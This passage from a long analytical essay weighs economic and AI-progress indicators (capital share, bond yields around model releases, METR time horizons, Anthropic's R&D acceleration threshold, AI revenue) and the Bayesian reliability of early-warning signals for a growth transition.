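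Productivity growth is more a result of the acceleration than an early sign of it, and it can rise for other reasons. Nordhaus accepts that this test can't distinguish his mechanism from others.

For the capital share, he extended the trend since 2000 in a straight line and found that it would reach 80% around 2100, give or take 20 years. He calls this exercise primitive. It is also an odd test of acceleration, because a straight line assumes that the share rises at a constant rate, while in the model it can rise faster as effective capital grows faster. The projection therefore estimates how long the change would take if nothing sped up. Part of the recent rise may also come from housing or measurement errors.

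The Bureau of Labor Statistics put labour's share of output in American business outside farming at 53.8% in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since its series began in 1947. That leaves about 46% for capital and everything else. At Nordhaus's rate of 0.47 points a year, the share would reach 80% in the late 2090s, so another decade of data has barely changed his date. (The Bureau's definitions don't match his exactly.)

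The ratio of capital to output is an ambiguous test, even within the model. Once output is proportional to effective capital, the ratio of effective capital to output stops rising, and the ratio of ordinary capital to output falls. A flat or falling ratio could therefore mean either that no acceleration is coming or that one is well advanced.

The sixth test responds to people such as Hal Varian, then Google's chief economist, who thought official statistics were missing an explosion of productivity in Silicon Valley. If computers were improving faster than the statistics showed, the companies that use them should appear to produce more from the same inputs. Nordhaus found no broad sign of this. But the test can't detect improvements in products that go straight to consumers, such as mobile phones, and he agrees that statisticians have underestimated some of these improvements.

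### The tests in 2026

In *Tracking the economic singularity*, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab now updates three of Nordhaus's measures every month: productivity growth, the capital share and the information capital share. The lab dropped the elasticity and unmeasured productivity because it could find no reliable, regular estimates, and it dropped capital relative to output because theory doesn't settle whether the ratio should rise or fall.

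It added output growth, interest rates, energy use and a measure of how close the economy is to machines that build machines. This last measure is the share of spending on a product that ends up as payment to capital rather than labour, counted across the whole supply chain. If the share for electronics reached 100%, people would no longer be needed anywhere in that chain. This is a good indicator because few other changes in the economy could push it close to 100%.

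On 1 July 2026 the twelve indicators stood as follows, and the group saw no decisive evidence of a transformation.

| Rating | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong evidence | Capital share of income; software and research as a share of business assets |
| Mild evidence | Real interest rates; information equipment as a share of all equipment; software compared with research; electricity generation |
| Neutral | Output growth; two measures of productivity growth; capital's share along the electronics supply chain; the highest such share in any industry; total energy use |
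| Contradictory | None |

A "strong" rating means less than it might seem to, because a series can earn it just by rising at the same pace after 2010 as before. The group estimates each trend up to 2019, holds it flat from its 2010 level and simulates how far ordinary variation would carry the series. A result at or above the 95th percentile counts as strong evidence, and one between the 80th and the 95th as mild. The group describes both of its strong indicators as continuing their historical trends.

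If the twelve series were independent and nothing had changed since 2010, we would expect two or three to reach at least the mild category by chance. Six have, but several overlap because software counts in more than one. Small movements can also change a rating. In an earlier edition, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab rated interest rates neutral but gave the same written comment.

According to Fortune (2026), Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford lab, estimated that American productivity grew by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double its average over the previous decade. His own lab's ratings for productivity are neutral, which is a useful check on that estimate.

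### Why expected growth should raise interest rates

All these series describe what has already happened. Bond prices depend on what investors expect, so they could in principle change decades before output does.

The argument starts from the Ramsey relation, named after the mathematician Frank Ramsey:

r = ρ + θg

Here r is the real interest rate (the rate after inflation), ρ measures impatience, g is the expected growth of consumption per person, and θ measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. Someone who expects to be ten times richer has little reason to save today and would rather borrow. Interest rates must rise until enough people are willing to lend.

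With ρ at 1%, θ at 1 and growth of 2%, the real interest rate is 3%. If everyone expects growth of 30%, the rate is 31%. Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, gets a similar figure in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), where growth of 30% leads to interest rates of about 35%.

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish apply this to AI. They point out that the prospect of catastrophe should also raise rates, because people who expect to die soon don't save for old age. So if investors expected transformative AI soon, real rates should be high whether they thought it would make everyone rich or kill everyone. When they wrote, real rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating it.

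The argument works best against people who are nearly certain that a transformation is coming. Suppose investors think the world will be transformed well before a bond matures, with probability p. The repayment would then be worth almost nothing to them, because they would be either very rich or dead. The bond's value falls to 1 − p times its earlier value, and its yearly yield rises by −ln(1 − p) divided by the number of years to maturity.

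| Probability of transformation before the bond matures | Rise in a 10-year yield | Rise in a 30-year yield |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 points | 0.35 points |
| 25% | 2.9 points | 1.0 point |
| 50% | 6.9 points | 2.3 points |

A 10% chance of transformation within thirty years would raise the yield by only about a third of a percentage point. Low long-term rates are therefore good evidence that investors don't consider a transformation likely, but they don't necessarily show that investors have ruled it out.

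Rates also move by much more than this for ordinary reasons. The yield on ten-year inflation-protected Treasury bonds rose from about −1% in late 2021 to roughly 2.5% in October 2023, mainly because the Federal Reserve raised interest rates to fight inflation. If the rise had been due to news about AI, it would have meant that the perceived chance of transformation within a decade had risen from zero to 30%. The yield was a little under 2% at the end of 2025.

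The industrial revolution would have been hard to see in bond prices too. British growth per person rose by perhaps one percentage point, and the Ramsey relation with θ at 1 implies that the real rate should have risen by about as much. British government bonds yielded around 3% in the early 1750s and slightly less in the 1890s, and wars in between pushed the yield up by more than a point.

Economists also disagree about whether interest rates would rise or fall. Nordhaus wrote that with superintelligent capital, real interest rates would fall to zero, which is hard to reconcile with his own model, where each unit of capital produces more and more. Maresca later made a more careful case for falling rates. In the abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate drops to nearly zero, and the extra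 return that investors demand for holding shares rises from 6% to over 20%. This could happen, for example, if the gains go to owners of risky assets while the savers who set the price of safe bonds expect to consume less.

### Bond yields around AI releases

If we can't interpret the level of interest rates, we might still learn from how they react to news. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, studied US government bond yields around the release of major AI models. The first version used 15 release dates, according to MIT Sloan, and the July 2026 revision uses 30, for flagship models that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI released between November 2022 and December 2025.

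The study adds up daily changes in yields over a window of 15 or 30 trading days on either side of each release, using a regression to handle overlapping windows. Because many other things move bonds, it repeats the calculation 5,000 times with random dates from the same years. A second check keeps the release dates and shifts the bond data backwards or forwards by up to 199 trading days.

Long-term yields fell around the releases, by more than a tenth of a percentage point on average for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. Most of the fall began 10 to 15 trading days before the release, perhaps because outside testers already had access to some of the models. After a correction for testing many bonds at once, random dates would produce a result this extreme about 4% of the time with the shorter window. The figure for the longer window is 13%, which is weak evidence.

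Andrews and Farboodi used Metaculus forecasts of when general AI will arrive to separate good news about AI progress from bad. The median forecast moved earlier around 17 releases and later around 13. Yields fell significantly only around the first group, and the corrected result for that group held in both windows when compared with random dates.

News of faster AI progress went with lower interest rates, the opposite of what the simple argument predicts. In the study's basic model, this would mean that each release reduced either expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome (extinction or limitless abundance) by about 0.1 points. Over 30 releases, the first figure adds up to 1.5 points, which is most of normal growth, and it is hard to believe that investors became that pessimistic. Other possible explanations are that AI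 shifts wealth to rich people, who save more of it, or that it improves the government's finances and makes its debt safer.

The results hold up under several checks, including dropping any one release. That check matters because two models came out four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023. Dropping two or three well-chosen dates can make the results statistically insignificant, though their direction stays the same.

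Other evidence makes the finding harder to interpret. Shares in Nvidia, whose chips several of the laboratories use, moved around the releases much as they did around random dates, which is surprising if the releases carried important news about AI. Björkegren found in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) that yields rise around releases of open models, which anyone can download and run. When these releases are included, the cumulative effect is hard to distinguish from zero. The ten-year Treasury yield was also higher at the end of 2025 than in November 2022, so if the releases did lower yields, other factors more than offset the effect.

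Andrews and Farboodi reasonably conclude that investors take the possibility of transformative AI seriously, but their results can't show whether investors expect faster growth. Investors could also be wrong. Someone who correctly expects growth to explode in 2045 and bets against long-term bonds may lose money for years first, so few people have much reason to correct bond prices.

### Telling a warning from an investment boom

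Some of the series that should rise before an acceleration also rise when companies spend heavily on a technology that later disappoints. Building data centres, for example, raises spending on computers, demand for electricity and possibly interest rates. Looking at the series together is more informative than looking at each one alone.

| Series | Approaching acceleration | Boom that disappoints |
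|---|---|---|
| Capital's share of income | Rises faster and faster | Rises with profits, then falls back |
| Spending on computing as a share of all costs | Keeps rising as computing gets cheaper | Rises, then falls back |
| Productivity outside the computing industries | Speeds up in many industries | Changes little |
| Capital's share along the electronics supply chain | Rises towards 100% | Roughly flat |
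| Long-term real interest rates | Probably rise, though some models predict a fall | Rise while companies borrow, then fall |

The first four changes together would be a serious warning, especially if they continued through a recession. Higher interest rates could strengthen that warning if they rose in several countries at once and neither government borrowing nor central banks explained the rise. In July 2026 the Stanford indicators were closer to the right-hand column. Capital's share, information equipment and electricity were up, but productivity and the electronics supply chain showed no change.

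The clearest evidence against an approaching acceleration would be several years in which AI became much better and cheaper while its share of total costs stayed flat or fell. That would suggest an elasticity at or below 1, with human labour or something else still limiting output. But the elasticity could rise later, when machines can do whole jobs instead of parts of them. Nordhaus thought the displacement of labour was far off and would "flash warning signals" in time for people to prepare. He is probably right if the elasticity is 1.25, because capital's share would then rise for decades. If the elasticity instead stays near 1 until machines can do nearly everything and then jumps, the historical series will look normal until shortly before growth accelerates.

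## Changes in the pace of AI progress as a signal

Economic data could look normal until very late, so some researchers track AI progress directly. If AI causes the next transition, developers must build systems that can do most kinds of work before businesses can use them to raise world output, so AI's abilities should improve before output rises. They might also improve at an unusual pace, because developers use their own models for research and better models could speed it up. Developers release models every few months, so observers get new data much more often than they do from yearly growth figures.

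### A faster pace or a rising one

People use "accelerating" for two different patterns. In one, growth steps up once to a faster exponential, as when the time AI takes to double some ability falls from seven months to four and stays there. In the other, each doubling takes less time than the one before, which is superexponential growth. A new training method could cause a single step, while a strong enough feedback loop would keep raising the pace.

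Here are two imaginary series for the length of task that AI can complete. In the second, the first doubling takes four months and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before it.

| Months from start | Doubling every four months | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| 12 | 8 hours | 10 hours |
| 24 | 64 hours | 415 hours |
| 36 | 512 hours | 3.8 million hours |

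The second series reaches infinity after 40 months, but after a year it is only about 30% ahead of the first. Real measurements are much less precise than that. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, runs from under 3 hours to about 12 hours.

### The length of task AI can complete

That interval comes from METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR collects programming and research tasks, estimates how long each would take a skilled person, and tests models on them. Models usually fail more often on tasks that take people longer. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The horizon was about 3.5 minutes for the first version of GPT-4, from March 2023, and 320 minutes for Opus 4.5.

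In January 2026 METR revised its set of tasks and recalculated the trend.

| Period | Doubling time with old tasks | Doubling time with new tasks | Growth per year with new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

The doubling time gets shorter as the starting date gets later, but either a single jump or a steady rise in the growth rate would produce this. When METR revised its estimates, the doubling time since 2024 fell by 20 days, although the models hadn't changed. The estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, while the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%.

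By April 2026 the doubling time since 2023 was 129 days, according to Globaia, a website that tracks AI data. Later readings of "about four months" are similar. The January figure for the same years was 131 days, so the pace had hardly changed. Comparing the April figure with January's other figure of 89 days would wrongly suggest a sharp slowdown, because that figure excludes 2023.

Models have since become too capable for the tests to measure reliably. The longest horizon in April was about 17 hours, and METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable. It had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated how long the others would take. When Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, the newsletter Understanding AI pointed out that nobody could tell whether the latest acceleration was real or a statistical artefact. Todd found in *Are the last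 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Opus 4.6 was slightly above the trend at a 50% success rate and roughly on it at 80%.

The tests may also understate what models can do. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, a METR researcher describes how AI agents wrote a web browser and a compiler, projects that would take a person weeks or months. The results weren't perfect, but they were better than the agents' measured horizons suggested. The researcher doubts that colleagues at METR can devise new tasks fast enough to keep up.

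### Superexponential forecasts

According to Todd, many people expect the time horizon to eventually grow superexponentially because an AI that has learned to plan and correct its errors well enough for tasks that take several weeks should also manage tasks that take several months.

The time horizon could grow superexponentially without any feedback loop. Suppose a model makes mistakes at random, on average one for every 20 hours of human work, and any mistake it doesn't repair ruins the task. If it repairs none, its horizon is 20 × ln(2), or about 14 hours. If it learns to repair half its mistakes, the horizon doubles to 28 hours. At 90% it is 139 hours, and at 99% nearly 1,400. The horizon goes to infinity as the share of repaired mistakes approaches 100%, even if that share rises steadily. A superexponential time horizon would therefore be important evidence about what AI can do, but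 it wouldn't prove that AI research was speeding up.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that Kokotajlo now leads, gave considerable weight to superexponential growth in its April 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*. In one version of the forecast, each doubling of the time horizon took 10% less time than the last, as in the imaginary series above. In June 2025 titotal, a physicist who blogs under that name, objected that there were far too few data points to justify this curve. Other curves fitted the data about as well and gave very different forecasts.

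The assumption also largely determines the forecast date. With a first doubling of four months, ten doublings take 26 months, twenty take 35, and a hundred take almost exactly 40. The forecast date is therefore never more than 40 months away, and it hardly depends on how capable AI is today or how capable it has to become. Anyone who uses such a curve needs separate evidence that the doublings are getting shorter.

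### A step in 2024

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from more than fifty tests into one score per model, is the best long series for testing this. Epoch AI found that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards, but warned that the figures from before 2023 are very uncertain. It also found that METR's time horizon began growing about 40% faster in October 2024.

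Both changes came around the time developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Since the first of these appeared in September 2024, the best score has risen at a steady 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI. The rate among non-reasoning models was only 6 points a year.

The recent speed-up in AI progress looks like a single step up in pace rather than a continuing acceleration. Epoch AI fitted several curves, including a hyperbola, to four measures of AI ability and checked how well each curve predicted results left out of the fit. Three of the four measures had sped up since 2023, and two separate straight lines predicted those three best. For the time horizon, Epoch used the logarithm, so a straight line means exponential growth. If the pace had been rising all along, the hyperbola should have done better. But with so few years of data,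 a curve that had only begun to bend upward could easily have predicted the results less well than two straight lines.

The post *METR Time Horizons* gives a reason to expect the faster pace to be temporary. Developers have been rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewarded for success. Reinforcement learning was once a small part of their spending on computing, but once it becomes a large part, it can't keep growing faster than the total. The author therefore expected progress to slow in 2026 or 2027.

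Globaia put the best score at 174 in November 2026. GPT-5 had scored 150 in August 2025, and growth of 14 points a year would have raised that to about 168 by November 2026. So the newest model, Claude Fable 5.2, was about five months ahead of the trend. One model is weak evidence of a new step, since the uncertainty range for a single score can be 7 points wide.

A further problem is that the index's units may not represent equal amounts of improvement. The essay *General capability* compares the index to IQ, where the statistical model determines the size of each interval. If the gap between 160 and 170 represents less improvement than the gap between 130 and 140, a steady rise in real ability could look like an acceleration.

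### Inside Anthropic

The strongest evidence of a second step comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewed about fifteen people. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They would not have been surprised by a speedup of 1.3 or 3 times.

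On Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, its models gained about 15 points a year before October 2025 and have gained 29 a year since, which is 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). That interval covers only one way of doing the analysis. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable choices gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

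Adding other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. If Anthropic was behind its rivals in 2025, some of its later speed came from catching up, and 1.4 is the better estimate for AI as a whole. If its rivals had tuned their earlier models more closely to the tests, 1.4 is too low. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR also warned that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case almost any later pace would look fast.

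Outsiders could hardly have found this acceleration themselves, because much of it is in models that Anthropic hasn't released. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that someone who looked only at public models could reasonably see one jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise an unchanged pace. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors.)

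METR guessed that AI's help with research accounted for about 80% of the speed-up in October 2026, and that other causes were probably more important in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so the public has to take much of this on trust.

### How strong the loop would have to be

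A twofold speed-up can occur even when a feedback loop is dying out. Suppose that each time AI gets twice as good, it makes research m times as fast, and that the next doubling needs d times as much research because the easy improvements are gone. If staff and computing stay the same, the next doubling takes d/m times as long as the last.

| Gain in research speed per doubling (m) | Increase in difficulty per doubling (d) | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Pattern |
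|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.4 | 117% | Progress slows |
| 1.4 | 1.4 | 100% | Exponential |
| 1.6 | 1.4 | 88% | Superexponential |

AI speeds up research in every row, but progress keeps accelerating only if m is greater than d. Finding out whether it is would require measuring the speed-up repeatedly as AI improves. Three estimates from the autumn of 2026 are at least 1.5 in Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, 1.7 in its documentation for Haiku 5.5, and 1.9 from METR. These partly reflect different data, so they are not a clean series of measurements. METR's figure is higher than the Haiku 5.5 figure mainly because it includes newer unreleased models. If newer models keep raising the estimate, that would suggest the pace is rising, but a few models are not enough to establish this.

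The laboratories' reports show rapid change in how much of the research AI does. Anthropic divided the work of building its models into 378 kinds of task and had Claude rate how much of each AI did. Globaia reports that the share that Claude led rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August, though people still approved the results and no part of the work was fully automated. Claude's ratings exactly matched those of staff 59% of the time, while two members of staff matched each other only 35% of the time.

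The share of work that AI leads isn't the same as its effect on speed. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. In a note for METR (2026), Thomas Kwa worked out what this could mean for a researcher's output. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time, a standard economic formula (Cobb-Douglas) gives

researcher's output = 8^0.5 = 2.8 times as much

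This assumes that the extra code is as good and as concise as the old. Kwa's other models also gave estimates of more than double, though some of his colleagues at METR disagreed. One reader objected that when code is easy to produce, people write more of it to test ideas but don't find good ideas more often.

Even if the figure of 2.8 is right, progress would speed up by less, because research also needs computers to run experiments. If progress depends equally on researchers' work and on computing, making researchers 2.8 times as productive speeds it up by a factor of about 1.7, the square root of 2.8. A similar gap may explain why Anthropic's staff, in informal polls, put their productivity at around 12 times what it would be without AI while the company's progress only doubled. METR treated those polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little effort.

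Globaia reports that on 10 November 2026 the AI Futures Project put METR's findings into its model. The project estimated that AI alone was speeding up AI progress by a factor of about 1.7, about five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Three months earlier, even its most bullish forecaster had given less than a 4% chance of a pace that fast. If the speed-up was a single step, 2027 should bring about two years of progress at the old rate. If each gain speeds up the next, the model projects four to five years' worth. All six authors now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down.

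Writers at the publication Scheme replied that a one-time jump, perhaps from one bigger training run, fits the data equally well. They put superintelligence around 2030 if the true speed-up is only 1.2 to 1.5. Their explanation is hard to reconcile with METR's confidence that computing wasn't the cause, but they are right that about a year of faster progress isn't enough to distinguish a one-time jump from a feedback loop. In September, the technology writer Ramez Naam also gave a fair reason to doubt a feedback loop. On his reading, OpenAI's models had made little progress on the company's tests of real research tasks, and a feedback loop depends on progress there.

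### A threshold set in advance

Hanson chose scientific journals as the sign of the industrial revolution two centuries after it happened. Anthropic has said in advance that its signal is a sustained doubling in the pace of AI progress that is attributable to AI. Setting a threshold beforehand makes it harder to pick whichever measure looks alarming, or to dismiss an alarming one later.

Anthropic had first concentrated on a later stage. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and criticised it for overlooking that research might accelerate greatly before AI could do all of it. In its August report, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." In September, it still considered the threshold unmet.

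Anthropic was less certain in the private version of its August report. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the report's central estimate was just below 2, and Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated 1.97, slightly less than a factor of 2, from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's mid-July models posed little catastrophic risk but thought they might already have crossed the early-warning threshold.

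The threshold is much harder to judge because it requires AI to be the cause. If the overall pace has doubled and AI is responsible for 80% of that (on a logarithmic scale), AI's own contribution is 2^0.8, or about 1.7, and the threshold hasn't been met. For AI to contribute a factor of 2, the overall speed-up would have to be 2^(1/0.8), or about 2.4. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 extends both below and above 2.4, and its figure of 80% is a rough guess. Ajeya Cotra, also at METR, nonetheless concluded from the assessment that the threshold had probably been crossed.

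If AI progress doubles its pace, each year spent confirming that the speed-up is sustained brings two years' worth of progress at the old rate. Whoever sets a warning threshold should therefore specify in advance how certain people must be that it has been crossed, and perhaps require precautions when the best estimate gets close to it.

Outsiders also need a way to check the verdict. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the missing details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. This is a reasonable concern, but the redactions leave the company with most of the evidence on whether its own warning has been triggered. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stood against its policy.

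### From AI progress to world output

AI research could speed up tenfold without affecting world output if nobody found much use for the results. Revenue is the most direct link between AI research and world output, because customers pay only for AI they expect to be useful. AI revenue has grown very fast. Anthropic's annualised revenue (a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve) tripled in the first quarter of 2026 to about $30 billion. It was approaching $45 billion by early May, and Reuters, citing a source, reported that it had passed $65 billion by the end of July.

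Those figures already show growth slowing. Tripling every quarter means 81-fold growth in a year, while the rise from May to July is equivalent to roughly fivefold growth a year. Fivefold is still extraordinary for a company of that size, but AI started from a very small share of the economy. The combined revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI in August was still about 0.1% of world output.

Most fast-growing sectors slow down as they get larger, so the important question is how quickly AI will. Data from the investment firm ICONIQ suggest that the growth rate of successful software companies tends to fall by a third to a half each time revenue doubles. The table starts with AI revenue at 0.1% of world output and growing fivefold a year, and applies those reductions to the continuously compounded growth rate.

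| What happens to growth in AI revenue | Revenue after 5 years, compared with today's world output | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at fivefold a year | Over 300% | – |
| Falls by a third with each doubling | 2% | 5.5% |
| Falls by half with each doubling | 0.9% | 1.7% |

The scenario in the first row is impossible unless the world economy is transformed. In the second, AI becomes one of the world's largest industries but adds only about half a percentage point to world growth in the fifth year. Statisticians would need many years to confirm an increase that small. In the third, revenue grows additively, by the same amount every year.

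Revenue is an imperfect measure of AI's contribution to output. Part of it pays for chips and electricity, which other industries produce, and when AI gets cheaper, people can use far more of it without spending more. But revenue could still be used to set a test now. If AI companies slow down as software companies have, their revenue will be growing by roughly 20% to 50% a year by the time it reaches 1% of world output, or a little over $1 trillion. If it is still growing fivefold a year at that point, the usual slowdown has not happened, and at that pace AI would make up half the world economy in about three years.

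## How reliable a growth signal would have to be

If AI revenue reached 1% of world output while still growing fivefold a year, we would have to estimate how likely a transition had become. The answer depends on how likely a transition was beforehand and how often the same sign appears when no transition follows. It also depends on how often the sign appears before real transitions, but this usually matters less.

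### What a signal does to the odds

Suppose the chance of a growth transition in the next 20 years is 5%. Suppose also that a signal precedes 80% of transitions and appears in 10% of the 20-year periods that don't lead to one. Out of 1,000 periods, 50 lead to a transition, and the signal appears in 40 of them. It also appears in 95 of the 950 that don't. The chance of a transition after a signal is therefore 40 out of 135, or about 30%.

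If the signal appears in only 2% of the quiet periods, the false alarms fall from 95 to 19. The signal is then right 40 times out of 59, or about 68%.

Bayes' theorem gives the same results:

odds after the signal = odds before × (share of transitions it precedes / share of quiet periods it appears in)

A 5% chance is odds of 1 to 19. With 10% false alarms, the ratio in brackets is 8, so the odds become 8 to 19. With 2% false alarms, the ratio is 40 and the odds become 40 to 19. The table keeps the detection rate at 80% and varies the starting chance and the false alarm rate.

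| Quiet periods with a false alarm | Chance after a signal, if it was 1% before | If it was 5% | If it was 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4% | 17% | 41% |
| 10% | 7% | 30% | 59% |
| 5% | 14% | 46% | 74% |
| 2% | 29% | 68% | 88% |
| 1% | 45% | 81% | 93% |

Catching more transitions helps little. If the signal preceded every transition instead of 80% of them, the chance that a transition follows a signal would rise only from 30% to 34%. A signal that preceded 40% of transitions, but gave false alarms in just 2% of quiet periods, would raise that chance to 51%.

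Whether 30% is enough depends on the precaution being considered. Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues (2026), in *From trends to optimized forecasts*, a paper on warnings of climate tipping points, note that a precaution with no cost should be taken without waiting for a warning. More generally, a precaution that fully prevents a loss is worth taking if its cost, as a share of that loss, is lower than the chance of the event. In the example with 10% false alarms, that chance is about 1% without the signal and 30% with it. The signal therefore affects only decisions about precautions that cost between about 1% and 30% of the loss, since cheaper ones are worth taking anyway and more expensive ones aren't worth taking even after an alarm.

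### What two transitions can establish

Nobody knows the false-alarm rate of any growth signal, and the only way to estimate it is to count how often the signal appears in quiet periods. If it has appeared in none of n quiet periods, the usual 95% upper limit on its false-alarm rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For ten periods of 20 years, the limit is 26%. Showing that the rate is below 10% takes 29 periods without a false alarm, or 580 years, and showing that it is below 2% takes 149 periods, or almost 3,000 years.

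The record of successes is even shorter. By the same reasoning, a signal that preceded both farming and industry could still miss more than three-quarters of transitions. A third success would raise the lower limit on its hit rate only from 22% to 37%.

Another way to judge a short record is Laplace's rule of succession, which starts by treating every possible rate as equally likely and estimates the rate as (successes + 1) / (trials + 2). Two hits out of two give a hit rate of 3/4, and no false alarms in ten quiet periods give a false-alarm rate of 1/12. The ratio of these rates is 9, which raises a 5% chance to 32%. So a signal with a perfect record over two transitions and two centuries of quiet would be barely more convincing than one known to give false alarms in 10% of quiet periods.

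A perfect record over two transitions is also easy to find by searching through many series. A meaningless series that gives a signal in a tenth of all periods has a 1% chance of giving one before both transitions. Someone who tries a hundred such series has a 63% chance of finding at least one that did.

### Where the starting odds come from

The 5% in the example was arbitrary, but Erdil tried to estimate the starting odds from history. By Hanson's figures, hunting lasted about 8.9 doublings of world output and farming about 7.5, while industry has had about 10 so far.

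Erdil assumes that the number of doublings in a growth mode follows an exponential distribution. This means that a mode has the same chance of ending in each doubling, however long it has already lasted. He doesn't know what that chance is, so he averages over the possible values, giving more weight to those that fit the two completed modes and the length of the present one. With his assumptions, the calculation reduces to

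chance of lasting x more doublings = (26.4 / (26.4 + x))²

where 26.4 is the sum of the three counts and the power is the number of completed modes. For two more doublings, which take about 40 years at the present pace, the result is 86%. So there is a 14% chance that the present mode ends within two doublings.

To get from 14% to even odds, we would need evidence about six times as likely if the end is near as if it isn't. That factor is not large, since the signal with 10% false alarms has a factor of eight. Erdil thought the evidence from AI available when he wrote fell far short of it. One commenter replied that a starting estimate based on two past transitions is so weak that observations of the present world could easily outweigh it. They disagreed about whether anything in AI up to then deserved that much weight.

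The 14% depends heavily on the assumed distribution. Erdil also tried a Pareto distribution, under which a mode becomes less likely to end the longer it lasts. Elsewhere he used a flat 10% chance per doubling, because the industrial mode has lasted about ten doublings. The lognormal distribution, added here for comparison, assumes that modes have a typical length. The table applies all four assumptions to the same counts.

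| Assumption | Chance of ending within two doublings | Doublings until an even chance of having ended | Factor needed for even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto | 5% | 175 | 20 |
| Exponential | 14% | 11 | 6 |
| Flat 10% per doubling | 19% | 7 | 4 |
| Lognormal | 42% | 3 | 1.4 |

After 175 more doublings, the world economy would be about 10^52 times its present size, a factor larger than the number of atoms in the Earth. The Pareto version gives such futures non-negligible probability, so Erdil reasonably preferred the exponential one. The lognormal gives a high chance of a transition soon because the two earlier modes lasted 8.9 and 7.5 doublings. That suggests modes last about eight doublings and this one is overdue, but two numbers can easily be close by luck.

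The four assumptions give roughly a 2.5%, 7%, 10% and 27% chance of a transition over one doubling, or about 20 years. After the same signal, with a 10% false alarm rate, these chances rise to 17%, 38%, 47% and 75%. People who agreed about the signal could therefore still disagree about whether a transition had become likely.

### Slow recovery as an early warning

Ecologists and climate scientists have many more abrupt changes to study than economic historians do, and they have been testing early warnings on them for about two decades. Their best-known method is to look for critical slowing down, in which a system near a tipping point takes longer to recover from small disturbances. A 2009 review in *Nature* by the ecologist Marten Scheffer and colleagues popularized the idea.

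The usual picture is a ball in a bowl. If the bowl is steep, the ball rolls back to the bottom quickly after a push. As the bowl gets shallower, the ball returns more slowly, and eventually a small push can send it over the edge. An observer who can't see the bowl can still learn about its shape from how the ball moves.

In numbers, suppose that a fraction φ of each year's deviation from normal carries over into the next year, along with a new random shock:

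next deviation = φ × this deviation + shock

Then φ is the autocorrelation, which measures how closely each year resembles the one before. The system's variance, which measures how widely it swings, is the variance of the shocks divided by (1 − φ²). With φ = 0.5, 3% of a shock remains after five years, and the system's variance is 1.3 times that of the shocks. With φ = 0.9, 59% remains, and the variance is 5.3 times that of the shocks. So if recovery slows, the autocorrelation and the system's variance should both rise even if the shocks stay the same.

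This method is attractive because it doesn't require a detailed theory of the system, but it does need several conditions, which Du Plessis and colleagues set out. Something must be pushing the system slowly and consistently towards a point where its present state becomes unstable. The noise must be small and simple, and there must be enough good data to measure the recovery. Morr and Boers (2024), in *Detection of Approaching Critical Transitions in Natural Systems Driven by Red Noise*, stress that variance and autocorrelation are reliable only if the shocks are unrelated from one moment to the next and don't change in character. If droughts start to come in runs, for example, harvests will seem to recover more slowly even if farming is as resilient as before.

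### Neolithic farmers and Pueblo builders

Archaeologists have tried the method on human societies. In *European Neolithic societies showed early warning signals of population collapse* (2016), Downey, Haas and Shennan studied Europe between about 8,000 and 4,000 years ago, when populations grew quickly after farming arrived and then became unstable and collapsed. They used radiocarbon dates as a proxy for population.

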